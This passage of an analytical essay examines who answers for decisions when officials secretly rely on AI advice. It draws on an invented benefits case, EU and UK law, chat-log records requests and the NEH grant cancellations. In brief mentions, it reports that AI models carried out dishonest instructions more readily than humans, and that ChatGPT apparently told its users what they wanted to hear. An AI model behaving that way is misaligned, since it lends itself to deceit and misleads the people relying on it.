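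A decision can turn out well even if the person who signed it can't explain it. Suppose a physician adopts the AI's diagnosis, the patient gets worse, and the family asks why she chose that treatment. "The system is right 83% of the time on cases like this, and I'm right 36% of the time" is an honest reason for trusting the system, but the family still wouldn't know which symptoms pointed to the disease or what else she ruled out. They may be satisfied with that answer, as most people are with a blood test that their doctor couldn't perform or explain. Someone who has lost their benefits and wants to know what was wrong with their claim has more reason to object, because an accuracy rate gives them nothing to dispute.

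A signatory can also make deference a decision she answers for. She might tell her hospital that she will follow the system on a certain class of scans, what evidence convinced her, and the error rate at which she would stop. She would then be judging the system instead of each scan. Others can challenge that judgement only if she discloses the arrangement, however good her results are.

Asking for reasons is a weak test for deference, because people can easily produce reasons for an answer they got from a machine. Jones and colleagues' students had to give a reason with every final answer, including the wrong ones that the model had persuaded them to accept. It is probably more revealing to ask about things that the AI's advice didn't contain, such as what the signatory thought before she saw it, which fact in the file counted most strongly against it, and what would have made her reject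 it. A caseworker who thought the case through should find these questions easy, but one who didn't could use a chatbot to prepare answers.

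## What records must show, and what they miss

If a signatory can rehearse her answers with a chatbot, an overseer will want evidence created before the questioning began. Case files are good evidence of which documents an agency had and who signed on which day, but much weaker evidence of whether an AI system supplied the conclusion, because people can rely on AI at several points without leaving a record.

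### One decision, followed through the file

In an invented case, Ms Carver claims a benefit for people who can't walk 50 metres without stopping. Tom, a junior officer, prepares her case, and Ruth, a senior caseworker, signs the decision. Tom asks a chatbot on his own phone whether Ms Carver qualifies. The chatbot answers no, because a physiotherapist watched her walk 200 metres. Tom puts this in the case summary in his own words and tells Ruth that the claim looks like a refusal. Ruth agrees and has the agency's approved AI assistant write a letter explaining the refusal.

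| What happened | What the file contains | Where a trace might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Tom asked a chatbot through a personal account | Nothing | His phone and the chatbot company's servers |
| Tom retyped the answer | A summary under Tom's name | An odd phrase or an invented fact, if there is one |
| Tom advised Ruth aloud | Ruth's approval | Their memories |
| Ruth had the assistant write the reasons | A clear letter citing the medical evidence | The assistant's log, if the agency keeps it |

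The assistant's log is the only AI record the agency controls, and it would mislead an auditor. It shows Ruth asking for help with a letter after she had decided, which looks harmless. The question that settled the case is on Tom's phone. If the auditor asks Ruth whether AI influenced the decision, she will sincerely say no.

In Birmingham, an officer's missing notes at least left an obvious gap, but Ms Carver's file looks complete, so nobody has a reason to look for more.

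Ordinary computer records may help more than AI logs. Many case systems record who opened which document and when. If Ruth never opened the physiotherapist's note before approving the refusal, the letter's careful discussion of that note can't come from her own reading. Version histories can also show a long passage arriving all at once, although Tom avoided this by retyping. These records are better evidence of neglect than of thought, since Ruth could have left the note open on her screen without reading it.

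### Why a well-reasoned letter proves less than it used to

Courts and auditors rarely redo a decision. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that as the work of American agencies became too technical for outsiders to follow, the law increasingly replaced review of the substance with procedural requirements. Agencies had to keep records and give reasons, which judges could examine without being experts.

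A written reason is good evidence of thought only if it is hard to write one without thinking. Suppose half of an agency's decisions get real thought. Without AI, a convincing letter accompanies 90% of the thoughtful decisions and 20% of the others. The chance that a convincing letter reflects real thought is then

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%.

If everyone has a chatbot, and convincing letters accompany 95% of the thoughtful decisions and 90% of the others, the chance that a decision with a convincing letter was thoughtful falls to 51%. The auditor started at 50%, so she has learned almost nothing from the letter about whether anyone thought. These percentages are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever AI helps careless people write good reasons more than it helps careful ones.

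Officials already sign documents they had little part in writing. In 2025, the mayor of Everett, in Washington State, sent a member of Congress a letter urging him to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. ChatGPT wrote the whole letter from a staff member's three-sentence prompt. The mayor may well have supported the bill, but the letter's arguments aren't evidence of how she reached that view. City employees in the state have also used ChatGPT to write responses to audit recommendations, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. When an auditor asks an agency for a written explanation, a chatbot may therefore have written the reply.

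Reasons written after a decision can also omit the evidence against it, even when every sentence is accurate. Ruth asked for a letter explaining a refusal, so the assistant looked for evidence that supported one. People wrote one-sided reasons long before AI, but they had to go through the file to find supporting evidence and might have come across the rest.

The letter is still useful to Ms Carver because it shows her that the refusal rests on a 200-metre walk, and she can appeal on that point. An overseer can also check the letter against the medical file. But neither should infer from it that Ruth weighed the evidence.

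Caputo thinks AI can repair some of this damage. He proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record, documenting each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. He also expects AI to let courts and the public query large records cheaply, and so test an agency's evidence and assumptions instead of just confirming that paperwork exists. This seems right but incomplete. Software could compare Ruth's letter with every page of the medical file in seconds, but the dossier would do less for Ms Carver, because an agency can only write one for a system it knows about. Caputo notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, which is unlikely to include a chatbot on an official's own phone.

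### Records that demand only one kind of reason

Officials using some systems must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. One such system is the UK Home Office's immigration enforcement tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the information regulator. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets European citizens stay in Britain after Brexit.

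The Home Office released a redacted data protection impact assessment, separate manuals for caseworkers and managers, and several training guides, according to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). But it still wouldn't state explicitly which decisions the tool makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system.

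According to Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but can accept one without comment. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

The Home Office describes IPIC more reassuringly. In a decision notice from the information regulator, the ICO, it said that business rules produce a prioritised list of possible next actions and that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one. It set no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and "is not trained", so it may be a set of fixed rules rather than a system that learns from data, but the problem with the record is the same either way.

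Officials are under pressure to accept recommendations even when they have no target. An official with 40 recommendations to review in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each. If she needs five minutes to explain a rejection, she has half as long to examine a case she rejects as one she accepts. When she is tired or unsure, accepting is easier. Privacy International's account shows that the design favours acceptance, but it gives no rejection rate, so it doesn't show how often officials give in to that pressure.

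Recording reasons only for rejections also distorts what an auditor sees. Suppose 60 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and staff reject 50, including 30 of the wrong ones. The auditor can read 50 explanations, many of them perceptive, and conclude that the staff are thinking hard. The other 30 errors are among the 950 acceptances, which have no explanations to read.

Agencies have sensible reasons to ask officials to explain only rejections. Those explanations help designers find bad rules, and staff who must justify all 950 acceptances will soon just type "agree" each time. An agency could instead ask for reasons for a random tenth of acceptances, chosen just after the official clicks so that officials can't know in advance which ones they'll have to explain. In this example, they would explain about 95 acceptances for every 1,000 recommendations. Officials should also have as much time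 to reverse an acceptance as a rejection.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on these records. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for decisions about jobs, credit, benefits and migration. Three of the Act's articles are most relevant here.

| Article | What it requires | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
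| 12, record-keeping | Systems that can log events automatically | What the reviewer considered |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Evidence that anyone did so |
| 26, duties of organisations that use the system | Competent, trained overseers with authority, and logs kept for at least six months | Logs that the organisation doesn't control |

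The logging rules in *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mainly concern the AI system itself. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition, must also record who verified a result. A benefits tool's log can satisfy the article while recording only that the system recommended refusal at 10.02 and an officer approved the refusal at 10.03.

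The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires an organisation to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Organisations must keep the system's logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and an agency can't keep the history of Tom's personal account. His chatbot may not count as high-risk, because that classification depends largely on the purpose for which a company supplies a system. An organisation that puts a general chatbot to a high-risk use can take on the duties of a provider, but it is unclear how this would apply when a junior officer uses one in secret.

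A dispute can also last longer than six months. The Act doesn't apply to British police, but the Birmingham case shows the problem. A log of the Copilot search on 5 September 2025, kept for six months, would have expired in March 2026, and the police conduct investigators were still working that August.

None of the three articles is binding yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a regulation of 8 July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated this October, gives the new dates:

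- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields that include employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The amended Act keeps a grace period that gives some systems already on the market even more time, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

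Organisations that prepare early often produce the wrong evidence. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies point to an organisational chart as if it proved oversight. It wanted to see a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It also found that companies with a retention policy often can't show that the policy covers their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

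### A right that depends on whether a human decided

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already gives people in the EU some protection. Under Article 22, they have a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. These exceptions still require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision.

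The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection regulators have said that a token gesture isn't enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise she would have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not count as having made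 a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

The ruling helps people only if they can show strong reliance. That was fairly easy with SCHUFA, because everyone knew the score existed and the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Ms Carver has no such evidence. If she asks whether a computer decided her claim, the agency will check its log, ask Ruth, and honestly answer no. She will have no reason to invoke Article 22, or the related right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. She will also never get far enough to raise the unsettled question of whether the SCHUFA ruling covers a chatbot's one-off answer.

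She can still appeal the refusal in the ordinary way, but she will be arguing against Ruth's letter without knowing that its conclusion came from a chatbot's reading of one page. A borrower turned down by a private lender may have no appeal at all, so losing the right would hurt him more.

The rule also rewards agencies for keeping poor records. If an agency's logs show staff accepting 98% of recommendations within seconds, claimants' lawyers have good evidence that no human decided. An agency that logs nothing can still point to a signature. Regulators can counter this because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. They can ask the second agency how it knows that its staff decide, and treat "we have no records" as a failure to answer.

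Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The Home Office's claim that IPIC doesn't make decisions therefore depends on what officials do before they click "accept", and the tool doesn't prompt them to record that.

### Chat logs as public records and court evidence

Chat logs can show what the finished file leaves out, and outsiders have started asking for them. In Washington State, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its logs in instalments. Most of the conversations were mundane, such as debugging code or summarising meeting notes.

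A Bellingham city employee asked ChatGPT to help make sure a preferred company won a large city contract, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026). The city launched an independent investigation in response.

The Bellingham log is evidence that an employee hid their use of AI, but hardly evidence that they deferred to it. The employee seems to have known which company should win and wanted help arranging it. A finished contract document couldn't have shown this because it contains only the result, whereas a prompt can show what someone wanted before the AI answered. For example, "Does this claimant qualify?" leaves the conclusion to the AI, while "write a letter refusing this claimant" shows that the person, or somebody before them, had already reached one.

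An earlier request, Terse's *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)*, asked a Washington police department for all of its employees' ChatGPT conversations since March 2023, on city-owned devices or "used in job-related functions". That wording would cover a work question asked on a private phone, but the department would have to know about the phone and get its owner to cooperate. By October 2025, requests for chat logs were common enough that a lawyer, Schermetzler (2025), warned the state's ports about them in *Chatbot Logs & Record Requests*. He admitted that he had never used ChatGPT before writing the column. Many of the people who must find and release these logs probably have just as little experience with it.

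Courts can also compel people to hand over chats. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, decided by a Delaware court in March 2026, the evidence showed that the head of the games company Krafton had asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying up to $250 million to the sellers of a studio the company had bought. The judge rejected Krafton's stated reasons for dismissing the studio's leaders. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a fraud defendant's conversations with the AI assistant Claude about his defence weren't privileged. Another federal court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a litigant representing herself, so the law is still developing.

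Anyone investigating a particular decision should ask for the chat logs early, because they may not be available years later. In May 2025, a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, but that obligation ended in September.

### A minimal record

A better approach is to record the important facts when people make the decision. *Decision–action lineage* is one name for a record that links the source data, the AI's recommendation, the human decision and the resulting action. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define it with a minimum set of fields at each stage. They insist on separating a recommendation from a decision, which Ms Carver's file did not do.

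A short form is probably enough for an individual decision. Suppose Tom had used the agency's approved assistant, and the case system had hidden the assistant's advice from Ruth until she entered her own view.

| Field | Entry for Ms Carver's claim |
|---|---|
| People | Tom consulted the AI; Ruth signs |
| View before the advice | "Probably award. The consultant's letter on page 12 says she stops every 40 metres or so." |
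| Tool and version | Approved assistant, November version, with a link to Tom's conversation |
| Advice | Refuse, because the physiotherapist's note on page 7 records a 200-metre walk |
| Time spent | 14 minutes on the file before the advice, 9 minutes after |
| Final decision | Award |
| Reasons for agreeing | "The note is genuine and recent, so I have to deal with it." |
| Reasons for disagreeing | "Page 7 also records four rests. The advice left them out." |

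Four evenly spaced rests divide a 200-metre walk into five stretches of 40 metres, so Ms Carver qualifies. The chatbot's answer was based on a real fact but was wrong. Ruth found the error because the form gave her a reason to open page 7.

Ruth's reasons are just as important when she accepts the advice. An auditor can't check "I agree with the recommendation", but she can compare "I agree, and I checked that the savings on page 9 don't include her son's account" with page 9. A chatbot could write that second record too, so the auditor should check page 9 rather than trust the record because it is well written.

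The agency can keep one document like Caputo's dossier for each version of the AI system, with test results, and have the form point to it instead of describing the system again in every file. If the November version turns out to miss rests recorded in physiotherapists' notes, the agency can find every claimant the error may have harmed.

The form can't prove that Ruth's first view was her own, because she might have asked an AI on her phone before typing it. A warning sign would be if a caseworker's first views matched the AI's advice far more often than her colleagues' did on similar cases, though she may just be good at the job. Asking for a first view also tends to make people give the AI's advice less weight, which could make decisions worse where the AI is much better than the staff. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination of fields, so an agency should try the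 form on some cases and compare the error rates before requiring everyone to use it.

### What the record costs

The most predictable drawback is the time the form takes. If each form takes three minutes and 400 caseworkers each make 200 decisions a year, the total is 4,000 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. Forms also tend to get longer. Caputo describes an American air-quality rule that took three years to change a single number and came with a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a "concise general statement". An agency might reserve the full form for refusals and other decisions that hurt someone, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed to catch wrongful approvals, because the people who benefit from them don't complain.

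Privacy is harder to fix. A chat about Ms Carver's claim contains her medical history, and storing it creates another copy that somebody can leak or release by mistake. If the agency is subject to a public records law, staff will have to remove her details before answering a request. The agency can reduce the risk by linking to page 7 instead of copying it, and by setting a fixed deletion date after the appeal deadline. The form also records how many minutes Ruth spent on each case and every time she changed her mind, which a manager could easily use to rank her against her colleagues.

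If Ruth thinks that might happen, she may start to disagree with the AI for show. Almog's freelancers lost some accuracy by relying less on good advice, but a caseworker can look independent at less risk by rejecting trivial recommendations, such as the wording of a letter or a start date that makes no difference to the payment. An agency that reports only the override rate would count these rejections as signs of healthy oversight. An auditor can spot them by checking whether the disagreements ever change what a claimant receives.

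Staff can also avoid the form by going back to the AI tools on their phones. Recorded AI use would then fall, and a manager might conclude that they had become more careful. If use of the approved assistant drops soon after logging begins, but staff close just as many cases in the same time, some of them have probably moved to tools the agency can't see. The agency can make this less likely by keeping the logs out of performance reviews and making sure the approved assistant is at least as good as the free one on Tom's phone.

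## How to assign responsibility when hidden AI advice was wrong

A good record can show who consulted an AI advisor and who signed the decision, but it doesn't settle who was at fault if the advice was wrong. When nobody has disclosed the AI's role, the people harmed will usually blame whoever signed. A federal court in New York had to decide whether blaming the signer was right after officials used ChatGPT to help cancel more than 1,400 grants and sent the cancellation letters in another man's name.

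### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American government agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Congress gave its chair the final say on grants, but experts, staff and a council of private citizens review the applications first. NEH almost never took back a grant. An official with about two decades at the agency could recall only a couple of cases.

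In the first days of April 2025, grantees lost over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual writers sued, and federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated the connection of each grant made under President Biden to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or awarded grants.

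Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to the ones staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

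ChatGPT answered yes for a scholarly edition of Roman laws, because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answer the two men wanted. The wording of the question alone may explain the answers, since almost any humanities project has some connection to culture or identity.

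Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings in a list for NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald. A column headed "DEI Rationale" gave a reason for each entry. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written rationales in that column, but he could see that some didn't justify a cancellation. On 1 April he emailed Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their funding. He added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

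Neither McDonald nor the chief officers in Birmingham knew about the AI, but McDonald objected and they didn't. Telling him about ChatGPT might have strengthened his objection, but it wouldn't have given him the power to stop the cancellations.

DOGE staff drafted the letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside NEH. One version cited the president's agenda, did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and told people with urgent questions to contact McDonald. A historian who wrote to ask why she had lost her grant would have reached McDonald, who hadn't chosen it for cancellation and didn't know ChatGPT had been involved.

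### How ChatGPT's role came out

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision. None mentioned the use of AI or showed how the grants were selected. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to search properly, and it produced about 3,700 more. These documents and the officials' testimony showed what Fox had done.

The new evidence changed the result on one claim. In July 2025, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to prove that DOGE exceeded its legal powers. After the fuller record showed who was behind the same letters, she ruled that it had. An overseer who has seen only a signed letter should therefore treat any conclusion about responsibility as provisional. Few people who lose a grant or a benefit can afford a lawsuit that produces thousands of internal documents.

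### Why the signature didn't settle who decided

The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon didn't believe him, because the documents contradicted his testimony, and called his name on the letters "simply a fig leaf". DOGE controlled the lists, added grants to them, overruled McDonald's objections and sent the letters. When a lawyer asked McDonald why NEH had kept a grant for an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others, he had no idea.

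She had in effect asked whether the signatory could have refused and had his refusal upheld, and whether he could explain the choices made in his name. Auditors tend to ask only for the explanation. A well-briefed signatory could provide one without having had the power to refuse, so the outcome of his last objection is more revealing.

McDonald did control whether DOGE could use his name. He let it, and it is fair to ask him to answer for that.

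### Why the court didn't treat ChatGPT as a separate actor

The government also suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that there "is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and decided that a yes would count against a grant. It had then adopted the answers without meaningful review. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

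Fox also defended some of the answers under oath. ChatGPT had applied the label "DEI" to a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox agreed with the label because the film was "focused on a singular race". This left the government with little to argue, because Fox had either adopted the answers without reviewing them or reviewed them and agreed.

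McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for the invented cases in a brief. The comparison works because both the lawyer and Fox could have read the output before using it. It would work less well for someone who checked the advice carefully and was still misled, a situation the ruling doesn't address. The ruling also holds the government responsible, not Fox or Cavanaugh personally, because the plaintiffs sued them in their official roles.

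### What would have been unlawful without AI

Most of what McMahon objected to didn't depend on ChatGPT. DOGE had no statutory power over NEH grants, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox had read every application himself. Cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration violated the First Amendment. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrant", and McMahon treated these searches as explicit discrimination before she turned to ChatGPT's answers.

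Even the finding about DEI didn't depend on ChatGPT's mistakes. McMahon wrote that the government had targeted disfavoured ideas whether or not its classifications were coherent. A more accurate AI system would only have helped it find those ideas more efficiently. The case is therefore good evidence that a court can look beyond who signed a decision and whether a chatbot was used, but it can't show what a court would do if bad AI advice were the decision's only flaw.

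The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In a notice about the appeal, the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told grantees to keep filing their paperwork because the government had to comply in the meantime. The question of who decided could come up again on appeal, since McMahon settled it without a trial and despite McDonald's sworn account to the contrary.

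### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The attempt to blame ChatGPT resembles an older argument in philosophy. *The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets that condition. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. If it then causes harm, Matthias argues, it would be unjust to blame either of them, and there may be nobody else to blame.

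Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried instead that people would blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, even with little control over it, and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice, and they received much of the public blame for the crash.

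Neither theory was written about secret AI use, but both have implications for it. In the invented case of Ms Carver, Tom secretly asked a chatbot whether she qualified for a benefit, and Ruth signed the refusal without knowing this. While the chatbot's role stayed hidden, nobody would notice a responsibility gap, because Ms Carver would assume that Ruth had decided. The gap would appear only once the truth came out. Ruth could then say she didn't know, Tom could say he couldn't have predicted the error, and the chatbot company could say it never offered the product for benefit decisions.

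Elish's theory predicts that Ruth will take the blame, and secrecy puts her in a worse position than the pilots. Investigators knew the plane had an autopilot and could examine what it did, but Ruth doesn't know about the chatbot, so she can't ask anyone to examine it.

Tom is not a good example of a crumple zone, because he chose to consult the chatbot, wrote the question and could have opened the medical file. An investigator who treated him as a helpless operator would excuse too much.

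The responsibility gap also seems narrower for AI advice than for machines that act on their own, because a person has to adopt the advice before it does any harm. Fox couldn't have predicted ChatGPT's answer about Roman law, but he could have read it. The gap is more plausible when a careful person would have missed the error too, such as when a program misses a tumour that no radiologist could have seen. Even then, somebody at the hospital chose to buy the program and decided how much to test it.

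### Getting a machine to do what one wouldn't do oneself

People may also use an AI system because it lets them avoid giving an improper order. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could make money by lying.

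When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine that would report for them, about 75% were. When they only had to choose a goal for the machine, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12–16% were honest. Choosing profit let them benefit from lies without telling the machine to lie. AI models were also more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

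The experiments used small sums of money and didn't ask observers whom they blamed. They also don't explain Fox's behaviour very well, because he was open with colleagues about wanting to cancel grants. But they are another reason for an investigator to read the prompts in a chat log. NEH's own staff had looked at the same grants and found no connection to DEI, and Fox got a different result by asking ChatGPT a looser question.

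### How jurors judge people who follow or reject AI

Courts have decided few cases about bad AI advice, so the best evidence on how people assign blame comes from experiments. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the researchers varied what the jurors learned about an AI system. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

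| What jurors learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also found nothing, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem, and how often its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with using no AI, overruling a correct AI raised the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell by only 6 and 2 points, and chance could easily explain both differences. At least half of the jurors still held the radiologist liable in each case.

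In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard care or an unusual treatment, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor.

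Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability was unlikely to stop doctors from using AI and might even encourage it. This may be true of AI use in general, but their result also suggests that doctors have a reason not to record it. A doctor who receives unusual advice can't protect herself just by rejecting it. If the treatment goes badly, a lawyer can use the advice against her, so she would have been safer if nobody knew she had consulted the AI.

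Participants in both experiments read a short written story and did not deliberate as a jury. Neither experiment included a doctor who had hidden the AI's advice, so we have to use the published percentages to infer the incentive to hide it.

### When it pays to leave no trace

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to keep its AI system's findings on brain scans. It doesn't yet know which scans will lead to lawsuits. Let *r* be the share of future lawsuits over missed bleeds in which the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist overruled it. In the remaining lawsuits, the AI missed the bleed too. If jurors behave as they did in the experiment, the average share siding with the patient will be

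72.9% × *r* + 50.0% × (1 − *r*).

If the hospital keeps no record of the AI and jurors assume none was used, the share will be 56.3%. This equals the share with records when *r*, the proportion of lawsuits in which the AI was right, is about 28%. Above that, the hospital would do better in court without the records. For lung cancer, the break-even point is 11%.

The hospital would therefore have most to gain from destroying the records of a good AI system, since a good system would have caught more of the missed bleeds. Those records would also be the most useful for finding out which radiologists wrongly overrule the AI. Lawsuits make the problem worse because they arise only from bad outcomes, so juries don't hear about cases where a radiologist saved a patient by following the AI.

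The table also suggests that an organisation has less reason to fear its own records if it measures its AI system's error rates. When jurors learned the AI's error rates, 34.0% or 48.8% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case, depending on what the AI had found. Both figures are below the 56.3% for no AI, so keeping the records would help the hospital whatever the value of *r*. In the cancer case, the break-even point would rise from 11% to about 53%. The difference between 48.8% and 56.3% could be chance, but its direction makes sense, because a juror who knows that the AI often raises false alarms can understand why a competent doctor might ignore one.

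This calculation also assumes that the AI use stays secret. People judge hidden AI use more harshly when someone else exposes it, and courts can punish a party for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit. These risks probably deter a hospital from deleting its scan archive. They are less likely to deter a doctor who asks a chatbot on her own phone, because the hospital has no record for anyone to request. Nobody appears to have measured how many professionals hide AI advice for fear of liability, so this motive is plausible but unproven.

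### Where concealment sends the blame

Hiding the AI's role can put the blame on the signatory, on the junior who used the AI, or on first one and then the other. It also keeps criticism away from the organisation that made the tool and the one that bought it.

If Ms Carver appeals and wins, the agency will conclude that Ruth misread the medical evidence, and it may send her on a course about assessing mobility that she doesn't need. Ruth is partly responsible, since she signed without opening the physiotherapist's note, but the course wouldn't address that mistake. Tom will keep asking the chatbot, and the next senior caseworker will receive the same kind of summary.

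If someone finds the conversation on Tom's phone, he is likely to get the blame. He is junior, he broke a rule and he kept quiet about it, so blaming him is convenient for everyone above him. The agency can announce that a staff member misused AI and that it has dealt with the matter, without explaining why a senior caseworker approved a refusal based on a summary, or whether her caseload gave her time to do more. An investigator should be suspicious of any account that puts all the blame on the person with the least authority.

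The chatbot company may never hear about the error. Suppose caseworkers around the country ask the same chatbot about 1,000 medical notes, and it misreads 50 of them. If reviewers trace one in ten of those errors to the chatbot, the company will learn of five. The 5% error rate will look like 0.5%, and the other 45 errors will look like unrelated mistakes by 45 different caseworkers.

Buyers have the same problem. An agency that pays for an approved assistant will decide whether to renew the contract partly by how many complaints it has received about the assistant. If staff hide how much they rely on the assistant, they will also hide its failures, and the agency may use it for more decisions because its record looks clean.

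Not every bad answer is the vendor's fault, though. Fox gave ChatGPT a brief description and asked about any relation at all to a term he hadn't defined. Another company's chatbot might well have done no better. A vendor can learn from a failure only if the report includes both the question and the answer.

### Should the signatory answer for everything?

One simple solution is to hold the signatory responsible for whatever goes out under their name. This gives the person harmed someone to question, and it stops anyone from shifting the blame to a machine. It also gives Ruth a reason to ask Tom how he reaches his conclusions. If she could escape blame by proving that she didn't know about the chatbot, she would be wise never to ask.

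A rule that holds only the signer responsible can protect whoever arranged for someone else to sign. In the grants case, the government defended the cancellations by insisting that McDonald, whose name was on the letters, had made the decision. If McMahon had accepted that, her finding that DOGE had exceeded its powers would have lost its main support. McDonald would have taken responsibility for choices he had argued against, and the people who made them would have been harder to hold responsible.

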